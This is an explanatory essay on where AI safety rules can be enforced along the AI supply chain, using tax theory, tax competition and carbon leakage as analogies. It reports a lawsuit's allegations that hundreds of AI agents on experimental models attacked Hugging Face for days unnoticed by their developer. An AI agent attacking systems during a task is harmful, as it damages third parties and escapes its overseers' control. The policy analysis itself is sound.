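# Which links in the AI supply chain are immobile enough to anchor enforcement

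## What are the links in the AI supply chain, and who can regulate them?

The AI supply chain is the sequence of factories, machines, contracts and companies behind an AI model, from the equipment that prints circuits on silicon to the person who types a question. Governments that want to make AI safer can apply rules at different stages of this sequence, called links. Some links are much harder to move than others. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, while a trained model is a computer file that can be copied. A link works as an anchor if a rule there still binds most of the activity it targets after people have responded by moving, hiding or finding a substitute.

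### From the lithography machine to the user

Suppose a company in California wants to train a large language model. The chips it needs are made with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. ASML is the only seller of equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines. The US government can also restrict their export, because they contain American parts and US law covers some foreign goods that depend on American technology.

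The machines go to fabs, the factories that make chips. Only three companies use these machines to make advanced processors at scale: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, but has begun making some in Arizona. China's SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each fab is subject first to the government where it is located. Because almost every fab uses American tools or software, the US government can also bar a Taiwanese fab from making certain chips for certain customers.

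Companies that design AI chips usually own no fabs. Nvidia, in California, sells the most AI chips. AMD is its main American rival, Google and Amazon design chips of their own, and Huawei leads in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, has the decisive authority over American designs. It runs export controls, which require sellers to get a government license before sending listed goods abroad. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers at plants in several countries. Distributors and resellers handle some of these servers afterwards. By this point the number of firms involved has grown from a handful to hundreds, and a regulator who could count every chip leaving the fab may no longer know who owns them.

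Most of the servers end up in data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialized chips in one cluster, along with a large power supply. A few American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, own much of the world's data center capacity. The United States hosts the largest share of that worldwide capacity, followed by China. The local government has its most physical authority at this link, because it grants building permits and grid connections and can send inspectors inside.

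Many developers rent most of their chips under cloud contracts and use them over a network, which is known as remote access. If a company in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider, all three countries' governments have some claim to regulate the transaction. The provider can see who pays and roughly how much computing they use, so it could report this information to regulators. In an undated commentary from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, written while the EU's AI law was still before the European Parliament, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation proposed that cloud companies screen both their customers and the processes those customers run. BIS addressed cloud contracts again in a November 2026 rule.

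The developer trains the model on rented or owned chips, adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. Few companies can pay for this at the largest scale. Six American ones signed an accord on AI safety with the White House in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. China has several strong developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which answer to Beijing. The US government and the states where the American firms have offices can summon executives, demand documents and sue.

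The training run produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Whoever has a copy and enough chips can run it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, and after that no company controls this link in the supply chain. A government can order a developer within its reach not to publish weights, but it has no practical way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

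The last link is users, who are people and businesses in nearly every country. Each government has authority over the users in its own territory and may use that authority to set conditions on foreign companies that want to sell to them, as the EU does with its AI Act.

Governments can therefore regulate the chain on several grounds. A rule may apply because of where an activity happens, where the company is based, or where its customers are, which tax lawyers call source, residence and destination rules. Export controls can also apply because a product contains American technology. The same firm can also operate at several links. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents them out, trains models and serves users, so a rule that doesn't apply to it at one link may apply at another.

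### What a regulator needs in order to enforce a rule

Enforcement requires a party that authorities can find, a duty they can check, and a penalty severe enough to change behavior. Large AI developers are easy to find. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company is based. An anonymous person who downloads published model weights and removes their safeguards is much harder to sue.

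Checking is harder, because a regulator whose only source of information is the regulated company learns only what that company notices and chooses to pass on. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a task by themselves) running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A law requiring companies to report such incidents would have produced no report in those days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).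 These are allegations in a lawsuit, but the difficulty of checking does not depend on how the court rules.

Some duties are far easier to check than others. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Anybody can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor has done a useful job, and the accord sets no date by which the audits must finish.

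The accord also lacks the third element, since its pledges are voluntary. Shortly before the accord, President Trump set up federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) by executive order, but these are voluntary too, Roll Call (2026) reported in June. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later.

Some existing penalties are small relative to developers' revenue. A violation of SB 53, California's AI safety law, costs up to $1 million. The law's fuller duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost any of them at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Blocking a release or refusing to license more chips may be a better threat than a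 fine. Refusing licenses works because chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold, a property Sastry and colleagues call excludability.

### Denying access and imposing duties

These links are subject to two quite different kinds of rule. Export controls deny access to certain buyers. The US government uses them to keep the most powerful chips from buyers above all in China, and every chip that gets through counts as a failure. Safety duties let a developer train and sell its model on conditions such as testing it, reporting on safety practices, notifying the authorities of serious incidents or keeping the ability to shut the model down.

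A buyer under an export ban has no lawful way to get what it wants, so it will pay a great deal to get around the rule. A developer under a testing duty can comply, and will as long as that costs less than leaving. The pressure to evade should therefore be weaker for most safety duties than for a ban. But once the target is within reach, a duty is harder to enforce. Customs officers can stop a crate without the buyer's help, whereas testing a model requires access to it, staff who know what to look for, and a company that keeps answering questions. So figures on smuggled chips are good evidence of how easily hardware moves, but weak evidence of whether a laboratory would relocate to avoid a safety test.

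Duties also differ in what a company must control to comply. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer could carry out such an order for a model that runs only on servers it owns or rents. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and only the owners of those computers could comply.

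The two kinds of rule can work together. A government could make access to chips or cloud services conditional on meeting safety duties, and deny access to companies that break them. Several current proposals place similar conditions on releasing a model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

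### The laws and the links they attach to

The table shows where the main laws and federal proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Link | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Chips and chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad with US technology | Denies access without a license | In force since October 2022, with many revisions |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment and incident reports | Duties since August 2025; European Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
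| California SB 53 | Companies | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Companies | Safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill; not law |
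| MONITOR Act | Companies | Approval before release, with independent verification | Before the Senate since 3 December 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Companies | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability | House discussion draft; not law |

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which matters because the agents in the California case ran on models that OpenAI had not released. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once.

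Congress has also changed its position on whether federal law should override state AI laws. A draft bill in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. The original FRONTIER Act, in July, aimed for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If one of these bills passes in its present form, California and New York will keep their own authority over developers, who will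 still have some reason to care which state they are in.

Every safety duty in the table applies to companies. Only the export controls apply to hardware, and they serve a different purpose. Placing safety duties on developers is understandable, since they know the most about their models and can do the most to make them safer. But companies are one of the links that may be able to move. Employees, investors and customers tie a company to its current location, but it can set up a subsidiary in another country.

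If a state required expensive tests of every large model trained on its territory, a developer could rent chips across the border, train the same model there and sell it to the same customers. Every model trained in the state would comply with the rule, but residents would face the same risk as before, and the state would lose whatever it could see of the training when it happened locally. Economists who study taxation know this problem well and have worked out which taxes still work when the taxed activity can move.

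Sastry and colleagues recommend chips as a point of control because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable and come from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. These properties make a link easier to regulate, but they do not guarantee that it will stay where it is. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and circumvention among the limits of the approach.

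A link's value for enforcement depends on its coverage, the share of the risky activity that a rule there still catches after everyone has adjusted. Coverage equals the share of the activity that passes through the link multiplied by one minus the rule's leakage, which is the share of the targeted activity that escapes the rule. With invented figures, a link that carries 90 percent of the activity and leaks 60 percent has a coverage of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. A link that carries only 60 percent and leaks 10 percent has a coverage of 54 percent, so it is the better place for a rule even though less of the activity passes through it.

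## What does public finance say about taxing things that cannot move?

People respond to a tax by buying less of the taxed thing, making less of it or moving it elsewhere. Economists measure this response by its elasticity, the percentage change in an activity when its cost rises by one percent. Land is the standard example of something whose supply has an elasticity of almost zero. Its owner can sell or neglect it, but the number of acres stays the same whatever the tax. In 1927 Frank Ramsey worked out a general rule for setting taxes when some things respond more than others.

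### The inverse elasticity rule

The economist A. C. Pigou had asked Ramsey how a government should raise a fixed sum from taxes on goods while doing the least harm. As Stiglitz (2015), in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, explains, Ramsey found that the taxes should reduce consumption of every good by the same proportion. If the taxes are small, and the demand and supply of each good do not depend on the prices of the others, the best tax on each good follows a simple formula:

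t / p = k × (1/D + 1/S)

Here t is the tax per unit and p is the price, so t / p is the tax rate. D and S are the elasticities of demand and supply, written as positive numbers. The constant k is the same for every good and rises with the revenue the government needs.

Suppose households spend $100 million a year on salt and another $100 million on restaurant meals. The elasticity of demand is 0.25 for salt and 1 for meals, and producers will supply any amount at the current price, so 1/S is zero. The government needs about $10 million. The table compares three ways of raising it.

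| Tax on salt | Tax on meals | Fall in salt purchases | Fall in meal purchases | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.25% | 5% | $156,250 |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | $100,000 |
| 10% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | $125,000 |

The loss comes from purchases that people give up because of the tax. Buyers valued some of these at barely more than the old price and others at almost the old price plus the tax, so the average loss is about half the tax. Salt has a quarter of the elasticity of meals, so the best scheme taxes it at four times the rate. Raising all the revenue from salt would cause a larger loss, because the loss grows with the square of the rate. Doubling a tax doubles both the number of lost purchases and the average loss on each.

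Taxing one thing alone is justified only if its elasticity is zero. In a passage reprinted by Prosper Australia, a group that argues for land taxes, Ramsey wrote that in this case "the whole of the revenue should be collected off it". Stiglitz points out that economists knew this about land long before Ramsey.

Following the rule would put the heaviest taxes on things poor people cannot do without, because necessities tend to have low elasticities. This problem did not arise in Ramsey's model because he assumed that everyone was identical.

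The simple formula also fails when goods are linked. In Ramsey's example, a tax on sugar might reduce sales of damsons, which are small sour plums, by a larger proportion than sales of sugar. The government might then have to subsidize damsons. A good's elasticity therefore depends on what people use with it and what they could use instead.

Partha Dasgupta and Stiglitz later added that governments should tax pure profits, or rents, before they tax goods. A rent is income beyond what it takes to keep someone supplying a thing, so taxing it does not change how much they supply. If the government takes a share s of pure profits, the supply term in the formula shrinks from 1/S to (1 − s)/S, because part of the profit lost to a tax on the good would have gone to the government. In practice no government can take all pure profits, since it cannot distinguish them from the reward for an owner's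 effort.

### What happens when one place taxes mobile capital

Ramsey's government taxes a whole country. A town or small state has a harder problem, because investors can move their capital to a neighboring one. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) models a country of many identical localities, each with a fixed amount of land, and a fixed national stock of capital that moves freely among them. *A theory of interregional tax competition* (Wilson, 1986) presents a related model in which local governments hold down property taxes and public spending to attract capital.

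In a hypothetical town, the first dollar of capital earns 25 percent a year, and each further million dollars lowers the return on the next dollar by 0.2 percentage points because land and workers are limited. Investors can earn 5 percent elsewhere, so they put money into the town until the return on the next dollar there falls to 5 percent, which happens at $100 million. The town then produces $15 million a year, of which investors receive $5 million and landowners and workers receive $10 million.

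Now the town taxes capital at 2 percent of its value each year. At first investors keep only 3 percent, so they begin to withdraw their money. As capital becomes scarcer, the return on what remains rises. Investors stop leaving when the pre-tax return reaches 7 percent, because they then keep 5 percent again. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's terms, the marginal product of capital must equal r + T, the return available elsewhere plus the local tax.

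At that point $90 million of capital is left and the town produces $14.4 million. Investors receive $4.5 million and the town collects $1.8 million, which leaves $8.1 million for landowners and workers. They have lost $1.9 million so that the town could raise $1.8 million. The investors have lost nothing, since the $10 million they withdrew earns 5 percent somewhere else. Taking the $1.8 million directly from landowners would have cost them only $1.8 million, so taxing the mobile factor was a more wasteful way of taxing the people who could not leave.

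The waste grows with the rate. Wilson's 1999 survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, gives the condition for a local government that is doing the best it can:

MB = MC / (1 − τε)

MB is what residents would gain from a little more public spending, and MC is what that spending costs. The symbol τ is the tax as a share of the total cost of capital, and ε is the elasticity of demand for capital. In the invented town τ is 2/7 and ε is about 0.39, so the town should raise the tax to pay for another dollar of public spending only if residents value that dollar of spending at about $1.13 or more. Governments in this position will turn down some projects that are worth more than they cost.

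The result changes if every town adopts the same 2 percent tax. Investors then cannot avoid the tax by moving, so each town keeps its $100 million and the return after tax falls from 5 percent to 3 percent. Investors pay the whole tax, and landowners and workers lose nothing. Capital that is mobile for any one town is therefore immobile for all of them together. This assumes that the national stock of capital is fixed. Wilson notes in his survey that if people save less when taxes go up, some of the capital disappears instead of moving, but tax competition remains a problem.

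Coordination is hard because not everyone gains from it. When one town raises its tax, the capital that leaves adds to other towns' tax bases, a benefit the first town has no reason to count. Large places lose less capital than small ones when they raise taxes, because they are big enough to push down the return investors can get everywhere. They therefore tend to set higher rates, and small places undercut them. Wilson's survey shows that a small enough place can be better off with tax competition than without it, so it has good reason to refuse a common rate.

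Some economists think that competition among governments is healthy. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose among localities much as shoppers choose among stores, and later writers extended his idea to firms. If a firm's tax equals the cost of the roads, courts and other services it uses, the tax gives it no reason to leave. The waste in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model comes from taxing capital to pay for services to residents. Economists have applied the same reasoning to governments that compete by relaxing environmental standards.

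### Why firms sometimes stay and pay more

In the models above, capital earns the same everywhere and leaves at the slightest disadvantage. Real firms often earn more in one place than they would elsewhere, because their suppliers, customers and skilled workers are nearby. This extra profit is a location rent, and a government can tax part of it without driving the firm away.

Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, worked out how large that part is. In their model all industry has gathered in one country, the core, and firms earn more there because the others are there too. If a firm earns Ω times as much in the core as it would on its own in the other country, it stays as long as

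(1 − t) × Ω ≥ 1 − t*

where t is the tax rate in the core and t* is the rate in the other country. Suppose a firm would earn $125 in the core and $100 outside it, so that Ω is 1.25, and the other country's rate is 20 percent. Outside the core the firm would keep $80. It also keeps $80 in the core if the rate there is 36 percent, so the core can charge almost twice as much as its rival before the firm leaves.

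The core's government has to be more careful than this sum suggests, because the rival can cut its own rate to lure industry away. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, the core sets a "limit tax" just low enough to make such a cut unattractive, as a monopolist might hold down prices to keep a competitor out. If the rate goes too high, the firms leave together and the core loses the advantage that kept them there, so lowering the tax again might not bring them back.

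This makes the response to a tax hard to predict from past experience. In the example, no firm would leave at a rate of 30 or 35 percent. An economist who studied those two rates might conclude that the firms were immobile, and so badly underestimate how many would leave at 40 percent.

Location rents also change as trade costs fall. They are small when trade is very costly, since firms then have to produce near each group of customers. They are largest at intermediate trade costs and vanish when trade is free, since firms can then serve everyone from anywhere. Baldwin and Krugman compared this prediction with European taxes between 1965 and 2000. As trade barriers fell, corporate tax revenue as a share of GDP stayed fairly steady in richer core countries such as Germany and France. In Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece, it fell until 1984 and then rose. This doesn't look like a race to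 the bottom, but revenue as a share of GDP is a crude measure of how heavily a country taxes investment. A more careful measure covering 16 countries shows the average rate falling after the late 1980s.

Sunk costs, money a firm has already spent and cannot recover by leaving, also hold firms in place, but only for as long as the existing investment lasts. A company that has just built a steel mill will run it as long as sales cover the running costs, even if a new tax means it never earns back the price of the mill. But the company will take the tax into account when it decides where to build the next one. Location rents, by contrast, can also attract new investment.

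### How governments can change an elasticity

When income tax rates rise, people can report less taxable income by hiding some of it, taking their pay as lightly taxed capital gains, or changing the legal form of their business. How much they do so depends partly on audits, penalties and the wording of the tax code, all of which governments control. A government can therefore make the tax base less elastic by spending money on enforcement.

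In the salt and meals example, part of the high elasticity for meals might come from restaurants that take cash and hide the sale. Suppose inspections reduced the elasticity for meals from 1 to 0.25. The best rates would then be 5 percent on each good, and the loss would fall from $100,000 to $62,500. Inspections would therefore be worth up to $37,500 a year, before counting any tax recovered from hidden sales. A government that needed twice the revenue would have to charge about twice the rates and would gain about four times as much from inspections, so high-tax governments have the most reason to pay for enforcement.

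An elasticity estimated when enforcement was weak may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if enforcement improved. Measuring one tax base at a time can also mislead. If a business owner relabels $100,000 of salary as company profit, the personal income tax base shrinks by $100,000, but the corporate tax base grows by most or all of that amount. Kopczuk, who wrote a 2002 paper with Joel Slemrod on the optimal elasticity of taxable income, has since commented that research still does not deal adequately with such interactions between tax bases.

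### The Danish audit experiment

Third-party reporting, in which an employer, bank or other outsider tells the tax authority what someone has earned, makes income harder to hide. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a large experiment in Denmark on how much this matters. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

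The audits showed how much people had failed to report. Because people were chosen for audit at random, later differences between the two halves could show whether an audit made people more honest. The letters tested whether fear of a future audit had the same effect.

Taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of income that third parties reported, but on 37 percent of income that they reported themselves, according to the working paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so these figures imply that taxpayers evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall, and that nearly nine-tenths of this evasion came from the 5 percent of income that nobody else reported. The threat of an audit also raised substantial revenue, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

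The researchers concluded that evasion is low in rich countries more because of information than because of a moral reluctance to cheat. An employee who wants to hide wages needs the employer's help, and the employer usually wants to report them because wages reduce its own taxable profit. But the experiment randomized audits and letters, not third-party reporting, so other differences may explain part of the gap between 0.3 and 37 percent. People with self-reported income may differ from others in their willingness to take risks, and some kinds of income may be easier to hide for other reasons. The gap is so wide that these differences are unlikely to explain most of it. Third-party reporting would also work less well if the third party gained from not reporting.

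Some activities are hard for any authority to observe, such as driving, which Stiglitz notes that governments tax indirectly through gasoline. In poor countries, a government that cannot see most sales between farmers may tax fertilizer instead. This distorts how farmers grow their crops, but it may still be better than raising the money elsewhere. Governments often choose where along a chain of production to collect a tax based on who keeps good records.

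### Moving profits without moving factories

A multinational company can cut its tax bill without moving its factory, staff or customers. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in a country with a 30 percent tax rate. It transfers its trademark to a subsidiary in a tax haven, where the rate is 5 percent, and the subsidiary charges the rest of the company $60 million a year to use the name. The company now pays $12 million in the first country and $3 million in the haven, for a total of $15 million instead of $30 million.

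*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that multinationals shift 36 percent of their profits to tax havens, based on a comparison of foreign-owned and local firms' profitability in the same country. In several low-tax countries, foreign-owned firms were about ten times as profitable. Accounting is a likelier explanation than a real cause such as better technology, because neither the companies nor the places seem exceptionally productive. Outside the havens, the multinationals' affiliates were less profitable than local firms, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, *The missing profits of nations*, and local firms earned about the same in havens as elsewhere.

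Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that domestic profits in some high-tax countries would rise by about 20 percent if companies reported these profits where they earned them. The estimate treats the havens' unusual profitability as shifted profit, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Even a much lower figure would mean that multinationals' taxable profits are far more mobile than their factories. A government that looked only at factories would greatly underestimate how much of its tax base could leave.

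### Source, residence and destination taxes

How easily a company can escape a tax depends on what makes the tax apply. Take a company with its headquarters in France, a factory in Poland, most of its customers in Germany and a trademark in Bermuda. Poland can levy a source tax, which is a tax on the profits earned on its territory. The company could close the factory, but this would be slow and costly. It is much cheaper to have the Bermuda subsidiary charge the Polish one for the trademark. Poland can limit how much of these payments the factory may deduct from its profits, which would lower the elasticity of its tax base as described above.

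Under a residence tax, France can tax the company's profits wherever it earns them, including through its Bermuda subsidiary, because the company is based in France. If residence depends on where a company is registered, however, the company may be able to escape the tax by merging with a foreign company and taking on that company's residence, or its founders may register it abroad from the start. Governments can make this harder by counting a company as resident where its managers actually work, or by taxing companies that leave. The 15 percent minimum tax that more than 130 governments agreed on in 2021 relies partly on residence. When a haven taxes a subsidiary below that rate, the parent company's country can collect the difference.

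Germany can tax what the company sells to German customers. Value-added taxes work this way, since countries exempt exports and tax imports. This kind of tax, called a destination tax, doesn't depend on where the factory, headquarters or trademark are, so moving them doesn't reduce it. The company can avoid it only by giving up its German sales. In 2016 US House Republicans proposed a destination-based corporate tax, but Congress did not adopt it.

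Destination taxes can also be avoided. People seldom emigrate to escape a sales tax, but they do shop across a nearby border, and Wilson's survey notes that this matters especially in the European Union, where there are few border controls. Tax authorities also need a way to collect from a foreign seller with no office or property in the country, such as stopping its goods at customs or requiring payment companies to withhold the tax. A country's leverage over sellers also depends on the size of its market. A company will put up with a great deal to keep selling in Germany, but it might stop selling in a country that brings in less than the cost of complying.

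## Does the tax logic carry over to AI safety rules?

A safety rule, like a tax, makes an activity more expensive, and some of the people who would bear the cost try to avoid it. A developer facing a costly testing requirement has much the same options for avoiding it as a taxpayer has for avoiding a tax.

### Five ways out of a rule

A developer can move most cheaply before it invests, by building its next data center in another state. No existing site closes and no one moves away, so the loss is hard to see. Moving after investing means selling or abandoning what the company has already built, and sunk costs keep most firms from doing this until their equipment is due for replacement. AI chips are due for replacement after a few years, much sooner than a steel mill.

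A developer can also stay where it is and hide the activity, for instance by understating the size of a training run. It can substitute, getting a similar result in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as by improving a downloaded model instead of training a new one. Or it can have a different legal entity, such as a subsidiary or a friendly startup, do the training, much as the multinational in the tax example moved its trademark to Bermuda.

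These routes need different remedies. Inspections and third-party reporting discourage hiding, but do nothing about a data center that a company never built. Careful drafting can deal with changes of identity. For example, California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own, so a large company can't get below the $500 million revenue threshold by splitting itself up.

### Leakage and coverage

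Leakage at a link is

L = E / T

where T is the targeted activity that would pass through the link without the rule, and E is the part of it that escapes by any of the five routes. Activity that stops altogether is not an escape, since a regulator may be glad to see a reckless project end. If P is the share of all the risky activity that passes through the link, coverage is again

C = P × (1 − L)

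The figures in this example are invented. Half of the risky activity passes through a link that is hard to move, with an elasticity of 0.2, and 95 percent passes through a more mobile link, with an elasticity of 2. For simplicity, everyone who responds to the rule escapes it, so leakage equals the elasticity times the percentage rise in cost.

| Rise in cost from the rule | Leakage, hard-to-move link | Coverage, hard-to-move link | Leakage, mobile link | Coverage, mobile link |
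|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 49.5% | 10% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 49% | 20% | 76% |
| 25% | 5% | 47.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 40% | 8% | 46% | 80% | 19% |

The mobile link always leaks ten times as much as the hard-to-move link, but it still covers more of the activity as long as the rule adds less than 25 percent to costs. The hard-to-move link can never cover more than half of the activity, however well the government enforces the rule there.

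Rules that cost little can therefore work at links that could easily move, while expensive rules need a link that can't move. This resembles the inverse elasticity rule, which puts the heaviest taxes on whatever responds least. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a large developer very little, so it may work even though companies can relocate. A ban costs the buyer it shuts out far more. Better enforcement also makes mobile links more useful. If third-party reporting halved the elasticity of the mobile link, that link would be the better choice until the rule added about 53 percent to costs.

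Firms probably won't respond this smoothly. Baldwin and Krugman's model suggests that firms earning extra profit from their location might all stay until a rule used up that profit, then leave together.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties that they think make it a good point of control. A trained model does much worse, as the first three columns below show. The last column shows which way of escaping the rules each property helps to block.

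| Property | Computing power | Trained model | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Hiding the activity |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Carrying on after a supplier cuts off access |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Understating the activity |
| Concentrated supply | High | High | Substituting another supplier |

An AI chip has all four properties but is small enough to carry in a suitcase. Farmland, by contrast, can't be moved, but millions of people own it.

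Concentrated supply comes closest to immobility. Sastry and colleagues call the chip supply chain inelastic because entry is difficult and existing suppliers can't expand quickly, which is what low elasticity of supply means in tax theory. But it limits how many chips exist and doesn't determine which country they end up in. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that the concentration may not last. Detectability and quantifiability help a regulator roughly as employers' wage reports help a tax authority, by making a base harder to hide, but they don't tie it to a place.

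### Rules that are meant to change behavior

A tax on land works well because it changes behavior very little, but a safety rule is useful only if it changes behavior. The regulator wants the rule to strongly affect a company's conduct but have little effect on where it operates.

Immobility keeps a developer within a regulator's reach but doesn't ensure that it complies. Suppose testing a model costs a developer $20 million, moving abroad would cost it $200 million, and skipping the tests carries a 10 percent risk of a $100 million fine, for an expected cost of $10 million. A developer that cares only about money will stay and skip the tests. The regulator would have to double the fine or the chance of detection to make skipping the tests as expensive as running them.

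A safety rule must also target someone who can do the safer thing. A government could tax a chip factory heavily without driving it away, but the factory's managers can't test a model that someone else will train on their chips three years later. They can refuse to supply a customer, which helps only if somebody tells them which customers are breaking the rules.

Economists have long studied taxes meant to change behavior, starting with Pigou's proposal to tax activities that harm others. Carbon pricing is the best-known modern example, and the closest parallel to AI safety rules among regulations whose targets may move elsewhere.

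### How much pollution has escaped carbon pricing

Under an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and companies must hold a permit for each ton they emit. Carbon leakage occurs when the system causes emissions to rise elsewhere. Economists usually measure it as the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at home, which differs from leakage as defined above. If a country that emits 100 million tons cuts 10 million and other countries emit 2.7 million more as a result, the carbon leakage rate is 27 percent, but the emissions that moved are 2.7 percent of the country's original total.

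*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both forecasts and studies of what happened. Across 25 modeling studies, the predicted leakage rate ranged from about −8 percent to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. The predicted rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions the system covered. In one model, leakage through trade fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's efforts. Similarly, the towns in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model stopped losing capital once they all adopted the same tax.

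Chen and colleagues, however, studied observed leakage and found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, and none overall on emissions that companies shifted between their own sites. They did find a significant effect on investment, which was stronger in industries that use less heavy equipment. Sunk costs would lead one to expect this, since existing plants stay and new ones go elsewhere.

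The trade findings are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them come from years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many emissions permits for free. Companies that paid almost nothing under the rule had little reason to leave. But in China's pilot schemes, companies moved investment to other regions although permits averaged only about $5 a ton, so even a low-cost rule can drive investment away if moving is easy.

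Carbon leakage rates also vary widely by country and industry. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated rates for manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median was about 3 percent and the mean 14 percent, because small open economies and heavy industries such as basic metals had much higher rates. A small country that imposes strict AI rules alone would probably lose more than the typical figure suggests.

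Leakage can exceed 100 percent if the activity moves somewhere dirtier. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) reports several cases in which banning Bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers compete to earn digital currency, increased total emissions. Similarly, an AI developer that moved to a country with no inspections might become more dangerous than it was before the rule. A rule can also reduce harm outside the area it covers. Some Japanese companies covered by emissions trading systems in Tokyo and Saitama also cut emissions at sites elsewhere, and a developer that builds a testing process to satisfy one government may find it easiest to test every model the same way.

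The sizes of these effects may not carry over to AI. Cement is expensive to ship, but sending a model's answers abroad costs almost nothing, so a developer can move and keep its customers more easily than a cement maker can. But required testing may cost a developer a smaller share of its revenue than a carbon price costs a steel mill. The finding that new investment moves more readily than existing plants is more likely to carry over, because it depends on sunk costs, which data centers also have.

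Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* separates leakage of carbon from leakage of production and investment. With AI safety rules, politicians may use "leakage" for both lost jobs and increased danger, but only increased danger is a safety failure. A state might lose jobs to a safety rule without any increase in danger if the developer still had to meet equivalent rules in its new home.

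### When one escape is enough

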